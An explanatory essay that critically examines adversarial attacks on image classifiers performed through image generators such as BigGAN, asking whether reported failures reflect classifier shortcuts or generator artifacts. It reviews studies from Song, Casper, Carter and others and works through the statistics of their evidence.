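# Classifier Shortcut or Generator Artifact: Reading Attacks Run Through Image Generators

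## What an attack through a generator measures

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bee" or "fly". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks. Engineers train such a network on labelled photographs, adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match theirs. Training doesn't record which features of the photographs the network came to use. An adversarial attack is a search for images that a classifier mislabels. The best-known attacks add faint noise to a photograph. They work very well, but the noise looks random to people, so studying it teaches them little beyond the fact that the classifier can fail.

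Another family of attacks runs the search through an image generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. These pictures show recognisable things, which can suggest what the classifier relies on. If a gender classifier labels a generated picture of a short-haired woman "male", it may be relying on hair length, or it may be responding to something else in the face, because the generator drew the whole face and may have changed more than the hair.

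### Classifiers, generators and codes

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) uses $f(x)$ for the label that the target classifier (the model under attack) gives to image $x$, and $o(x)$ for the label a person would give. An error is any image where $f(x) \neq o(x)$. The classifier computes a confidence $f(y \mid x)$ for every label $y$ and returns the label with the highest confidence.

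A generator $G$ turns a latent code $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The code is a list of numbers, usually drawn at random from a bell curve, and is far shorter than the list of pixels in the image. A small change to the code can alter the pose, colour or style of the whole picture.

Most of the early attacks used a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN trains two networks together. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been added to photographs step by step. Once trained, it can start from pure noise and produce a picture. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion also take a written prompt, which steers the noise removal. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues,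 2024) describes both designs and notes a well-known weakness of GANs called mode collapse, where the generator learns only part of the variety in its training images.

Either kind of training rewards images that resemble the training photographs, but does not require the generator to be able to change one feature without changing the others.

### How the search runs

Song and colleagues attack a classifier by gradient descent on the code. Their GAN takes a label as well as a code, so they can ask for, say, a 3 and then look for a code whose 3 the classifier reads as an 8. They start from a random code $z^0$ and minimise

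$$\mathcal{L} = -\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid G(z, y_{\text{source}})) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2 .$$

The leading term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. $\mathcal{L}_1$ penalises any number in the code that moves more than a small distance from its starting value, which keeps different runs from all ending at the same image. $\mathcal{L}_2$ penalises images that an auxiliary classifier, trained with the GAN, no longer assigns to the source label.

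An attack through a generator doesn't need gradients. Maryam and colleagues use a genetic algorithm with three types of generator. The algorithm starts with a code whose image the classifier labels correctly and makes a population of slightly altered copies. For each copy, it computes the confidence in the expected label minus the highest confidence in any other label. It keeps the copies with the lowest values, swaps segments between them and adds new random changes. If a round brings no improvement, it doubles the size of the changes. The search stops when a value falls below zero, which means that the classifier has switched labels. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses a simpler procedure, which converts a photograph into a code with a trained inverter, samples codes in a thin shell around that code, and widens the shell until a generated image receives a different label.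 Evolutionary search remains in use, for instance in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025).

In all of these attacks, the stopping rule compares the classifier's output with either the label given to the generator or the label of the starting image, and nobody looks at the generated image until the search is over.

### Two networks in one result

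No step of the search measures $f$ alone. If $s(x)$ is the classifier's score for the wrong label, the slope of that score along the code is

$$\nabla_z\, s(G(z)) = J_G(z)^{\top}\, \nabla_x s(x), \qquad x = G(z).$$

Here $\nabla_x s$ describes how the classifier's score changes with each pixel, and $J_G$ describes how each pixel of the generator's output changes with each number in the code. If no small change of code produces a certain change of pixels, the product omits the classifier's response to that change, however strong it is. If one change of code alters two features together, the product gives a single number for their combined effect on the score.

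Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, reach the same point through probability. They review feature visualization, which runs this kind of search to learn what a unit inside a network responds to, with no intention of attacking anything. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the classifier's confidence and $p(x)$ the plausibility of the image under some prior, meaning a preference for some images over others that the search tool brings whatever the target. Then

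$$p(x, y) = p(x)\, p(y \mid x),$$

and each step of the search climbs the sum of two slopes, one from the prior and one from the classifier. With a flat prior, where every arrangement of pixels is equally acceptable, the search produces high-frequency rubbish that the network labels with confidence. With a generator in the loop it produces pictures, because the generator supplies a strong prior.

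There is evidence that both the classifier and the generator shape the result, but how much each contributes has to be measured. Nguyen and colleagues show the classifier's influence with a network trained on images whose colour channels had been swapped. A search through their generator returned pictures in the swapped colours, so the generator had not imposed its usual colours. Song and colleagues took generated digits that had all fooled one hardened classifier, kept those that people accepted as proper digits, and gave them to other networks. A standard network of a different design labelled 92.7% of them correctly, so most of these pictures stopped being errors when $f$ changed.

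Song and colleagues paired their adversarial digits with real ones and asked people to pick out the synthetic image. When the digits were made to attack one of the classifiers, people picked correctly 76.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the images contain generator artifacts, which are properties that come from the generator and are absent or rarer in photographs. Human ratings of realism cannot show whether a given artifact also affects the classifier's output.

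In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) arrange priors on a spectrum. At one end, the search can change any pixel, and it produces adversarial noise. Next come penalties on high-frequency patterns, then a requirement that the image keep its effect when shifted, rotated or rescaled. Learned priors such as GANs sit further along. At the far end, the researcher synthesises nothing and searches a dataset for photographs that produce the response. Along the spectrum, images become more realistic, but the risk of misleading correlations rises. Olah and colleagues value optimisation over browsing a dataset because it separates the features that cause a response from those that merely accompany the causes. A learned prior loses part of that advantage. It produces the most photorealistic pictures of any synthetic method, but they warn that it may be impossible to tell what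 came from the model and what came from the prior. Nguyen and colleagues repeat the warning two years later and list it as an open problem.

### What one successful image may support

People draw at least three different conclusions from an image that fools a classifier:

1. The classifier errs on this image. Call this the image claim.
2. It errs because of a feature that a person can name, such as short hair. This is the feature claim.
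3. It will err on photographs that have the feature. This is the photograph claim.

To establish the image claim, someone only has to look at the picture and disagree with the classifier. The feature claim is causal, and a single picture cannot establish it, because every feature of the picture was present when the classifier made the error. The photograph claim is the one that matters to anyone who deploys the classifier. It can be true even when the feature claim is false, if the named feature usually appears in real photographs alongside whatever actually causes the error.

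All three hold at once when the attack has found a shortcut, a feature that a classifier relies on because it correlated with the label in training, though it does not define the class. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under harder conditions.

Nguyen and colleagues report a case that looks like a classifier shortcut. They used a generator to search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees with no birds. When they then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still mentioned a bird. This is good evidence that the network can produce such a caption without a bird in the image, but weaker evidence that it relies on the branch, because the rest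 of the background also stayed in the photograph and, as Nguyen and colleagues note, the bias could be in the language half of the network.

### Other explanations of the same image

Another possibility is that the image does not show what its label says, in which case the classifier may not have erred. To check for this, Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images of each digit against each of two classifiers with mathematical guarantees against small perturbations. Five people labeled every image, with "none of these" as an option. Across all digits, people agreed with the intended label for 86.6% of the images against one classifier and 88.8% against the other, but for the digit 1 the figures were only 48.3% and 57.3%. The same procedure recovered the right label for real digits 99.6% of the time. In these runs, the weight $\lambda_2$ on the term meant to preserve the label was zero, which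 may have contributed to the lower agreement.

Song and colleagues' appendix argues that when generator and classifier disagree, the classifier is more likely to be wrong. For a random linear map, they bound the average change per output that a small change of input can cause, and the bound grows with the number of inputs and shrinks with the number of outputs. A generator turns a short code into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few outputs, so a small step in the code should change the classifier's label before it changes what the picture shows. But the argument treats both networks' weights as independent random numbers, which they aren't after training, and Song and colleagues call the assumptions strong. The 1s are also some evidence against the argument, because fewer than half of the supposed errors by one of the two classifiers were real.

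Automatic filters are a poor substitute for people when checking generated images. According to *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), automated validators pass images from generative models because those images share the statistics of the training data, while people may find the same images unrecognisable or assign them to another class. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, by Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), people labelled one face male that the generator was supposed to make female. Throughout the study, the researchers treated human perception, rather than the generator's settings, as the ground truth.

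Even when the label is right, the picture may contain a hidden motif, fine detail that changes the classifier's output while a person attributes the change to the visible object. One variant of the attack by Song and colleagues deliberately adds such detail by placing a small trainable noise pattern on the generated image and optimising it together with the code. On photographs of house numbers, this raised the success rate from 84.2% to 91.6%. The shape or colour of the digits would not explain those extra successes. An ordinary generator attack has no deliberately added noise, but the generator's own fine texture can have the same effect. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, considered whether their own attacks relied on hidden motifs, and used photographs to test whether the visible object was responsible, for example by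 pasting a traffic light into a picture of a bee.

The classifier really is sensitive to a hidden motif, and an attacker could exploit that. The image claim stands, and the only error is naming the visible object as the cause. That error matters for repairs, because training on new photographs of the object would leave the sensitivity to the fine detail unchanged.

Entangled features are a different problem, which can arise even when all the features are visible. Two features are entangled when a generator tends to draw or change them together, so that a search cannot vary one alone. Balakrishnan and colleagues had people rate 5,000 faces from StyleGAN2, a widely used face GAN, and fitted a direction in the code space to each attribute. When they moved along the direction for shorter hair, the faces also became more masculine. Making each direction perpendicular to those fitted to the other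 attributes removed the unwanted change. This correction covers only the attributes that people rated, which did not include earrings. The researchers later found that earrings might matter to the classifiers they were testing.

### A worked example with two features

The arithmetic of entanglement fits in a few lines. Let $a$ be the shortness of the hair in a face and $b$ the heaviness of the jaw, and suppose the classifier's score for "male" is

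$$s = w_1 a + w_2 b .$$

Suppose also that the generator ties the jaw to the hair, $b = \rho a$. Moving along $a$ in the generator then changes the score by

$$\frac{ds}{da} = w_1 + \rho\, w_2$$

per unit. Take $w_1 = 0$, $w_2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$. This classifier ignores hair completely. The search nevertheless finds that the score rises by 0.9 for each unit of shorter hair, and a person who sees the hair change will credit the hair. Cutting the hair in a photograph, with the jaw left alone, does nothing.

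A classifier with $w_1 = 0.9$ and $w_2 = 0$, which uses hair and ignores jaws, would have given the same 0.9. So would every other pair of weights on the line $w_1 + 0.9\,w_2 = 0.9$, and more searching with this generator cannot tell them apart. The generator's link between hair and jaw can also hide a dependence. With $w_1 = 0.9$ and $w_2 = -1$, the two effects cancel and the slope is zero, so the search finds no effect even though the classifier uses both features heavily. Making the directions perpendicular, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did, helps only if some code gives short hair without a heavy jaw, and no code in this generator does.

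A second generator with a different, known tie $\rho'$ supplies a second equation. If $m$ and $m'$ are the two slopes,

$$w_2 = \frac{m - m'}{\rho - \rho'}, \qquad w_1 = m - \rho\, w_2 .$$

With $\rho' = 0.2$, the second slope is 0.2, which gives $w_2 = 0.7/0.7 = 1$ and $w_1 = 0$, the correct answer. If the second generator also has $\rho' = 0.9$, it gives the same equation as the first, so the two searches agree perfectly but can't separate $w_1$ from $w_2$. This is a concern for generators trained on the same photographs, since they had the same correlations to learn from. Values of $\rho$ and $\rho'$ that are close but not equal also cause trouble, because they magnify errors in the slopes. If each slope has an error of up to 0.05, the estimate of $w_2$ is off by at most about 0.14 when $\rho' = 0.2$, but can be off by 1.0 when $\rho' = 0.8$. The method also requires measuring $\rho$ and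 $\rho'$, which means knowing that the jaw is the feature to measure.

The same ambiguity arises when explaining predictions from tables of data. Shapley values divide a model's output among its input features by averaging how much the expected output changes as each feature becomes known. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues used records of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they computed Shapley values by estimating the unknown features from the known ones, body mass index still received credit because it correlates with features the model uses. It received none under a second method, which breaks the correlations first. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a similar linear example, in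 which a feature with a weight of zero received as much credit as the feature it was correlated with.

Chen and colleagues defend both calculations, one as true to the data and the other as true to the model. A known drawback of breaking the correlations is that it can mean evaluating the model on combinations that never occur. A search through a generator is worse than either calculation because it keeps a correlation in place, so it is not true to the model, and that correlation is the generator's, which need not match the one in the photographs the classifier will classify. If real faces also had $\rho = 0.9$, the photograph claim about short hair would be true on average, but the feature claim would still be false. Refuting the feature claim would require changing the hair alone.

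### When the search finds nothing

A search can also end without finding an error. It may have run out of steps or stayed too close to its starting code, and both problems have obvious remedies. It may also miss errors because the generator rarely or never produces some images that exist in the world. This coverage gap has no remedy within the same generator.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, measured such gaps. They ran a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 kinds of object, over 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones, and compared how much area each kind of object covered. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. Bau and colleagues then took individual photographs and looked for the closest image that the generator's later layers could produce from any input. Those layers can produce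 every image the whole generator can, and more, so anything they can't produce, the generator can't either. The GAN left the missing objects out entirely, rather than blurring or distorting them, and filled in the scene where they had been.

Better generators have smaller gaps. On bedroom photographs, a summary measure of the mismatch fell from 428.4 for the weakest of three GANs to 22.6 for the strongest, StyleGAN, which still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people. These omissions leave no visible flaw, so a researcher who browses the output has no reason to suspect them. If a classifier fails on churches with a crowd in front, an attack through that church GAN will probably not reveal the failure, and the result would look the same for a classifier that handles crowds well.

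## BigGAN patches tested by pasting photographs into images

Casper and colleagues wanted to find errors that a person could describe in words and then reproduce with photographs. They attacked a ResNet50, a widely used classifier that sorts images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Their generator was BigGAN, a GAN trained on the same photographs to generate images of the same classes. Both networks could therefore have learned any correlation in those photographs.

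### How the search makes a patch

In the main version of the attack, the generator draws a patch, meaning a small square picture, and a program inserts it into a photograph. The search looks for a perturbation $\delta$ inside the generator that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[ L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\, y_{\text{targ}}\big) + L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big) \Big].$$

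Here $C$ is the target classifier, and $A(x,\delta,t,l)$ is the image made by applying transformation $t$ to the patch and inserting it into photograph $x$ at location $l$. As in the attack by Song and colleagues, the cross-entropy $L_{\text{x-ent}}$ is minus the logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the wrong label $y_{\text{targ}}$. The search averages over random photographs, locations and transformations (colour changes, blur, noise, rotation and perspective), so a patch scores well only if it works across many scenes. $L_{\text{reg}}$ always includes a penalty on total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, to discourage fine patterns.

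The averaging and the penalty give some protection against hidden motifs. Detail that fools the classifier only when every pixel has an exact value won't survive random blur and rotation. But a texture that tolerates a little blur might, and no term in the loss measures whether the visible object causes the error.

The perturbation changes the activations of a layer inside BigGAN rather than the latent code. The remaining layers turn these activations into an image, and they can produce images that no latent code leads to, which Bau and colleagues used when they measured coverage gaps. The patches may therefore be ones that BigGAN would not generate by itself, and the generator constrains this search less than it constrains a search over codes.

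Casper and colleagues also tried two variants. A region attack starts from a fully generated picture and replaces a square block of activations in one layer, so the generator produces both the scene and the insertion. Later layers combine information from distant parts of the picture, so the visible change is not confined to a square. A generalized patch is cut from a region attack. The program compares the picture before and after the change, smooths the differences, keeps the 10% of pixels that changed most, and pastes them into other images. Square patches covered a sixteenth of the image and the other two kinds an eighth. The square patches generally worked best. They are also the easiest to reason about, because everything outside the patch is a photograph.

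### Disguise brings in more networks

A patch could succeed by showing the target class. If it depicts a turtle and the classifier answers "turtle", the classifier has merely named something that is there. To avoid this, Casper and colleagues added three "disguise" terms:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \lambda_1\, TV + \lambda_2\, F_D(q) + \lambda_3\, H_{C'}(q) + \lambda_4 \log C'(y_{\text{targ}} \mid q).$$

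$TV$ is the total variation, and $q$ is the resized patch by itself. $F_D$ penalises patches that a discriminator $D$ classifies as fake. The entropy $H_{C'}$ is low when an auxiliary classifier $C'$ is confident in a single label, so this term favours patches that look like a specific thing. The last term penalises patches that $C'$ assigns to the target class, but nobody chooses what the patch will resemble instead.

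*One Thing to Fool them All* (Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, shows a patch that depicts an owl. The ResNet50 classified the owl alone as "great grey owl" with 81% confidence and a photograph of jeans as "jeans" with 98%. With a print of the owl beside the jeans, it classified the image as "loggerhead turtle" with 93%. The most recognizable object in a disguised patch may play no part in the error. Here, the disguise terms pushed the patch towards some class other than turtle, and it happened to end up as an owl, so the result doesn't show that the ResNet50 confuses owls with turtles.

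The networks used in these terms can also influence the patches. $D$ is BigGAN's discriminator, so it rewards the same kind of realism that shaped the generator. For $C'$, Casper and colleagues used two ResNet50s trained to resist adversarial noise, because those made the patches easier to interpret. Some of that clarity therefore comes from $C'$ and is not evidence about the target classifier. The last term also steers the search away from features that both $C'$ and the target classifier associate with the target class, and towards features that affect the target classifier but not $C'$. Such features may be useful to an attacker, but they are a skewed sample of what the classifier normally uses.

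A patch's disguise may also depend on its size. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane, and the classifier also labelled it a crane at full size. The crane's colours and patterning are somewhat like a pufferfish's. Casper and colleagues suggest that when the patch shrinks to fit into a photograph, the fine crane-like detail fades and the pufferfish pattern stands out. If so, the cause is visible, but a person who inspects the enlarged patch will probably name the crane. The researchers add that the pufferfish is much easier to see after learning that it is the target.

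Casper and colleagues switched off the disguise terms when making the patches that guided their tests with photographs. The generator and the total variation penalty therefore influenced those patches, but $D$ and $C'$ did not.

### Taking the generator away

To measure what each part of the method contributed, Casper and colleagues made patches in seven ways. One version used the full method, and the others left out the generator, one of the three disguise terms, all three terms, or the generator and all three terms. Leaving out the generator and all three terms gives an older method, introduced by Brown and colleagues in 2017, that changes pixels directly. For each version, they ran attacks with random target classes until they had 250 patches that the classifier did not assign to the target class when given the patch alone. They then averaged each patch's effect over 100 photographs.

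Of the seven methods, the pixel method fooled the classifier least, and its disguises had the third-lowest success rate. The version with the generator but no disguise terms did better, and it differs from the pixel method only in using the generator, so the generator made the attack stronger.

This ablation does not completely remove the generator's influence, because every search, including those over pixels, started from a BigGAN picture. Some of the pixel patches still faintly resembled the object they started from. Otherwise, they had more high-frequency patterns and less coherent objects than the other patches, so the coherent objects in the other patches must come largely from the generator. Those objects may or may not affect the classifier, since patches that mostly lacked them could also fool it.

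### Printed patches

Casper and colleagues made 100 more disguised patches, printed the ten with the highest mean confidence, and photographed each beside nine household objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The classifier labelled all nine objects correctly without a patch. With a patch, its mean confidence in the target over the 90 photographs was 0.312 (standard deviation 0.318), more than half of what the same patches produced digitally.

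Each patch appears in nine of the 90 results, so the results are not independent. If results from the same patch were no more alike than results from different patches, the standard error of the mean would be about 0.03. If each patch gave the same result beside every object, there would in effect be only ten results, and the standard error would be about 0.10.

Printing and photographing a patch changes its colours and loses fine detail, so whatever moves the classifier does not depend on exact pixel values. But surviving this process is poor evidence that a clear object moves the classifier, because patches with less coherent objects survived at least roughly as well. In the earlier version of the work, Casper and colleagues also printed ten patches made with the pixel method, which averaged 0.474 (standard deviation 0.423), compared with 0.312 for the BigGAN patches. With only ten patches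 of each kind, the difference could be chance, and they ran no significance test because of the dependence.

Fooling a second classifier is also weak evidence, for the same reason. Casper and colleagues trained patches against seven other networks and tested them on the ResNet50. Many failed, though a sizable fraction reached a mean confidence above 0.1. If a patch works on several networks, its effect doesn't depend on a quirk of one, but the networks could all be sensitive to the same texture.

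### Traffic lights and bees

Casper and colleagues asked whether the patches are adversarial because of their interpretable qualities or because of hidden motifs. To test this, they used the copy/paste attack, which inserts one natural image into another to cause a misclassification.

The procedure starts with a source class and a target class, such as bee and fly. The search makes patches that cause the classifier to label photographs of bees "fly". A person looks through these patches for motifs that resemble natural objects, then pastes photographs of such objects into photographs of bees. The patches for bee and fly contained colourful balls, and the person chose a traffic light. Pasting a traffic light into one photograph changed the classifier's label from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

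That traffic light came from a photograph, so BigGAN's fine texture cannot be necessary for the error. Something in the photograph is enough to produce it. This is much better evidence than a synthetic patch alone can give, but the coloured balls may not explain all of the synthetic patches' effect, because those patches may also have contained a hidden motif. Testing the synthetic and natural patches on the same photographs, at the same size, would help estimate how much of the effect the visible motif can reproduce.

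It is harder to interpret a failure, where the pasted photograph has no effect on the classifier. The synthetic patch may have relied on a hidden motif, the person may have misread the patch, or the photograph may have been a poor example of the motif. So this test can support the visible explanation but can't easily refute it.

The 55% and the 97% are also confidences in different labels, so their difference is not the size of the effect. The earlier version of the work gives the mean confidence in the target label before and after pasting, for three attacks and six photographs each:

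| Source and target | Motif | Before | After | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee to fly | Traffic light | 0.298 | 0.866 | 15 |
| Indian to African elephant | Blue colouring | 0.437 | 0.726 | 3 |
| Pufferfish to lionfish | Butterfly wings | 0.020 | 0.465 | 44 |

The last column, a rough conversion from the mean confidences, ranks the attacks differently from the "after" column. The pasted object moved the pufferfish photographs furthest toward the wrong label, while the elephant photographs were close to it from the start.

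### Earlier attacks of the same kind

People had already made copy/paste attacks without an image generator. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier, and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They arranged the activations on a plane so that similar ones lay close together, divided the plane into cells, averaged the activations in each cell, and used feature visualization to make a picture for each average. They could then sort the pictures by how much each favoured one label over another.

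When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side looked like the stitching on a baseball. The same detector seemed to respond to red stitches and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the top label became "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". Pasting noodles into a frying pan to produce "wok" had a weaker effect. That fits the atlas, where the noodle-like pictures favoured "wok" over "frying pan" less strongly.

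Carter and colleagues then tested ten pasted patches on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class. The label flipped to the target in about 40% of cases, and in about half when they picked the best corner and size. They caution that not every pair of classes yields such a patch and that they tested only one network. The photographs also came from the classifier's training set. Even so, a success rate over 1,000 photographs is far more informative than a few striking examples.

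Casper and colleagues describe two other earlier methods, which matched single neurons to verbal descriptions and used the network's weights to find unwanted associations. Neither lets a person choose a source class and a target class in advance and search for an object that makes the network classify the source as the target.

For comparison on their own pairs of classes, Casper and colleagues built a baseline inspired by the atlas, optimising images without a generator to raise the score of a single class. The images for "fly" gave limited evidence of anything like a traffic light, and those for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". Casper and colleagues suggest that this is because the baseline shows what is typical of a class, while their patches show what makes the classifier mistake a photograph of one particular class for another. That explanation is reasonable,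 and the distinction would matter more for similar classes. But if BigGAN had supplied the blue, the blue would also appear only when BigGAN was used. The test with pasted photographs has to decide between these explanations, and it shifted the odds least for the elephants.

Casper and colleagues did not use pasted photographs to test all the associations they report. For example, patches aimed at "bikini" showed light skin, but BigGAN was trained on ImageNet's photographs of bikinis and could have produced such skin whatever the classifier had learned. Earlier work by Carter and colleagues hints that the classifier is involved. They saw uniform skin colour in pictures of people that they made without a generator, and suspected that the training photographs were the cause. But they used a different classifier, and pasting different skin tones into matched photographs would be a far more direct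 test.

### Choosing the motif, the object and the photographs

Finding a convincing traffic light involved several choices. People picked the pair of classes and judged that coloured balls resembled a traffic light. In the earlier version, Casper and colleagues note that the clearest successes came from somewhat related pairs. For most of the attacks, they allowed themselves up to ten natural patches. They then displayed the six photographs, out of 50, in which the target confidence rose most, and the averages in the table cover only those six. Choices also come before any pasting. On their code page, they advise users to run several trials because success varies.

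Showing the best six photographs is a fair way to illustrate an attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. But as an estimate of how traffic lights affect photographs of bees in general, the best six are biased well upwards. If pasting an object shifted the score for "fly" at random, following a bell curve with a mean of zero, the six largest shifts out of 50 would still average about 1.6 standard deviations above zero.

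Trying ten objects adds to the bias. Even if they were picked at random from a large set of everyday objects, there would be a 40% chance that at least one ranked in the top 5% for how strongly it pushes bees towards "fly". A person could then easily find a resemblance between that object and something in one of the patches.

The traffic light result may not be a fluke. Testing a traffic light that Casper and colleagues had not already seen succeed, and averaging the results over all 50 photographs, would remove most of the doubt about selection.

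### What covering the bee could do

A pasted object also hides whatever was behind it. The classifier's confidences add up to one, so if the traffic light hides part of the bee and the confidence in "bee" drops, the confidence in "fly" will rise even if nothing about the traffic light resembles a fly.

It is possible to work out how far this can go. Let $p_b$ and $p_f$ be the confidences in "bee" and "fly" before pasting. If the only effect of the object is to lower the score for "bee", the other labels keep their proportions and share out the lost confidence. The confidence in "fly" can then never exceed

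$$\frac{p_f}{1 - p_b}.$$

In the leading example, $p_b$ was 0.55. To reach 0.97 in this way, "fly" would have needed a confidence of at least $0.97 \times 0.45 \approx 0.44$ beforehand, leaving about 1% for the other 998 labels. This is possible because bees and flies look alike. If "fly" had started at 0.30, the average for the six photographs, it could have reached at most 0.67 in this way, and the traffic light must have done more than lower the score for "bee". Anyone with the classifier's full list of confidences for the unaltered photograph could check where "fly" started.

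The ceiling applies only to the simplest kind of occlusion. Hiding a bee's stripes might make the rest of the insect look more like a fly and so raise the "fly" score directly. A grey square in the same place would then work as well as the traffic light. Similarly, an object that covers part of an elephant's ear might matter more for its position than for its blue color.

Casper and colleagues also ran the attack the other way round, searching for features that make the classifier label photographs of traffic lights as "fly", and they pasted in a bee. Nothing covers the bee, so occlusion cannot explain the label. But a small bee might look like a fly to the classifier in any scene, and Casper and colleagues do not claim that these images are necessarily adversarial. They use them to show that the search finds different features for different source images. Pasting the same bee into photographs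 of other scenes, such as fences and shop fronts, would show whether the traffic light contributes to the label.

Carter and colleagues anticipated the occlusion problem and compared each of their attacks with a patch of random noise. That controls for the area covered, but noise is unlike anything in the training photographs, and a classifier may respond to it differently than it would to an object. Random natural objects make a better control, provided they have the same size and position as the traffic light and go through the same selection, with ten tries and the best six of 50 photographs. Any effect the traffic light has beyond that of those objects is due to something about traffic lights.

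Even testing a full set of random objects would not show which feature of the traffic light causes the misclassification, because a photograph of one includes coloured discs, a dark case, often a pole and usually some sky. If colourful balls make the classifier label a bee as a fly, then real coloured balls should work, and the same traffic light in black and white should work less well.

### The limits that Casper and colleagues state

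Casper and colleagues describe their evaluation as a proof of concept for designing copy/paste attacks and say future work should test the method more rigorously. They report that requiring several properties at once, such as disguise and robustness to transformations, makes attacks slower to produce and less successful, so a person has to screen more of them. The quality of the generator also limits the approach. In the earlier version, they say even their disguised patches often have the slightly unnatural look of generated images.

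They found a repair that doesn't require knowing the cause. For five pairs of similar classes, such as alligator and crocodile, they trained the network on 1,024 images, half of them altered by the attack. Accuracy at telling the two classes apart rose by an average of 42 percentage points. The altered images contain both the visible motif and any hidden one, so the improvement is compatible with either explanation.

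For the diagnosis, they propose automating the search for natural patches and testing whether their tools help people rediscover trojans, which are associations that researchers deliberately plant in a network.

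## Automated search for photographs that act like the synthetic patch

In the test with traffic lights and bees, a person looked at synthetic patches, decided what they resembled, and searched for photographs to paste. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated these steps with a method called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). SNAFUE still makes synthetic patches with BigGAN, but only to decide which natural images to try. The final patches therefore can't contain BigGAN's fine texture, although BigGAN can still influence which images are tried.

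### How the program picks images

The target classifier is a ResNet18, a smaller relative of the ResNet50 used in the earlier tests. For each pair of source and target classes, the program trains 30 synthetic patches, much as in the earlier work, and keeps the 10 that fool the classifier best. An auxiliary classifier steers the patches away from looking like the target class, but the program uses no discriminator and no term that rewards realism.

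The program then shows each patch to the ResNet18 by itself and records the 512 numbers in the penultimate layer, which together are the patch's embedding. It does the same for a pool of 265,457 natural images from public collections. (The sizes that Casper and colleagues list add up to only 245,457, so one of the printed figures must be wrong.) The similarity between a natural image with embedding $u$ and a synthetic patch with embedding $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

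$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The program ranks each natural image by its highest similarity to any of the 10 synthetic patches. It skips images for which the target class is already among the ResNet18's ten most likely labels, and takes the 300 most similar of the rest. It pastes each of these at random positions into the 50 validation photographs of the source class, covering about 15% of each photograph, and keeps the 10 that most raise the confidence in the target class.

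Before comparing embeddings, the program gives less weight to features that vary a lot among the synthetic patches. It is also meant to give successful patches more influence by multiplying their embeddings by larger numbers. But cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length, so this multiplication cancels out. If the code follows the written description, the step only removes the least successful patch, whose multiplier is zero.

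Pasting every image in the pool into all 50 photographs would take about 13 million classifications per attack, while pasting only the 300 shortlisted images takes 15,000.

### Pairs of similar classes

Casper and colleagues ran 5,000 attacks, pairing each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes that the ResNet18 most confuses it with. They define a patch's success rate as the share of source photographs that the classifier assigns to the target class when the patch is present, minus the share without it. Of the 50,000 natural patches, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%.

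A control puts that figure in proportion. Casper and colleagues cut patches from the centres of real target-class images and screened them at the same ratio. Only 10.4% of these changed the label on at least half of the source photographs. SNAFUE's patches did so two-thirds as often, even though the filter had removed every image to which the classifier assigned an appreciable probability of being the target.

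The control doesn't measure how much the synthetic patches helped. Measuring that would require drawing 300 images from the pool at random and putting them through the same screening. A smaller experiment on 100 pairs offers limited evidence. Screening more natural images improved the results, but starting from 64 synthetic patches instead of 4 made little difference. Casper and colleagues think the synthetic patches are redundant with one another, which is plausible, but the result would look much the same if the screening accounted for most of the program's success.

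The successes were also concentrated in a minority of the pairs. The best natural patch reached 50% in 963 of the 5,000 attacks, which is 19.3% (the paper prints 19.5%). All 3,451 successful patches therefore came from those 963 attacks, an average of three or four each. Casper and colleagues also report that in all but one of the 5,000 attacks, some natural patch fooled the classifier on at least one photograph. This is much weaker evidence, because each attack has 500 combinations of patch and photograph, and the classifier already tended to confuse the two classes.

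The same 50 photographs were used both to choose the patches and to score them, which is also a reason for caution. If all 300 candidates had a true success rate of 35% and their measured rates differed only by independent chance, the ten best would average about 50% on the photographs used to select them. The real candidates' true rates do differ, so the inflation is probably smaller. Because the control went through similar screening, the comparison of 6.9% with 10.4% is more trustworthy than either figure alone.

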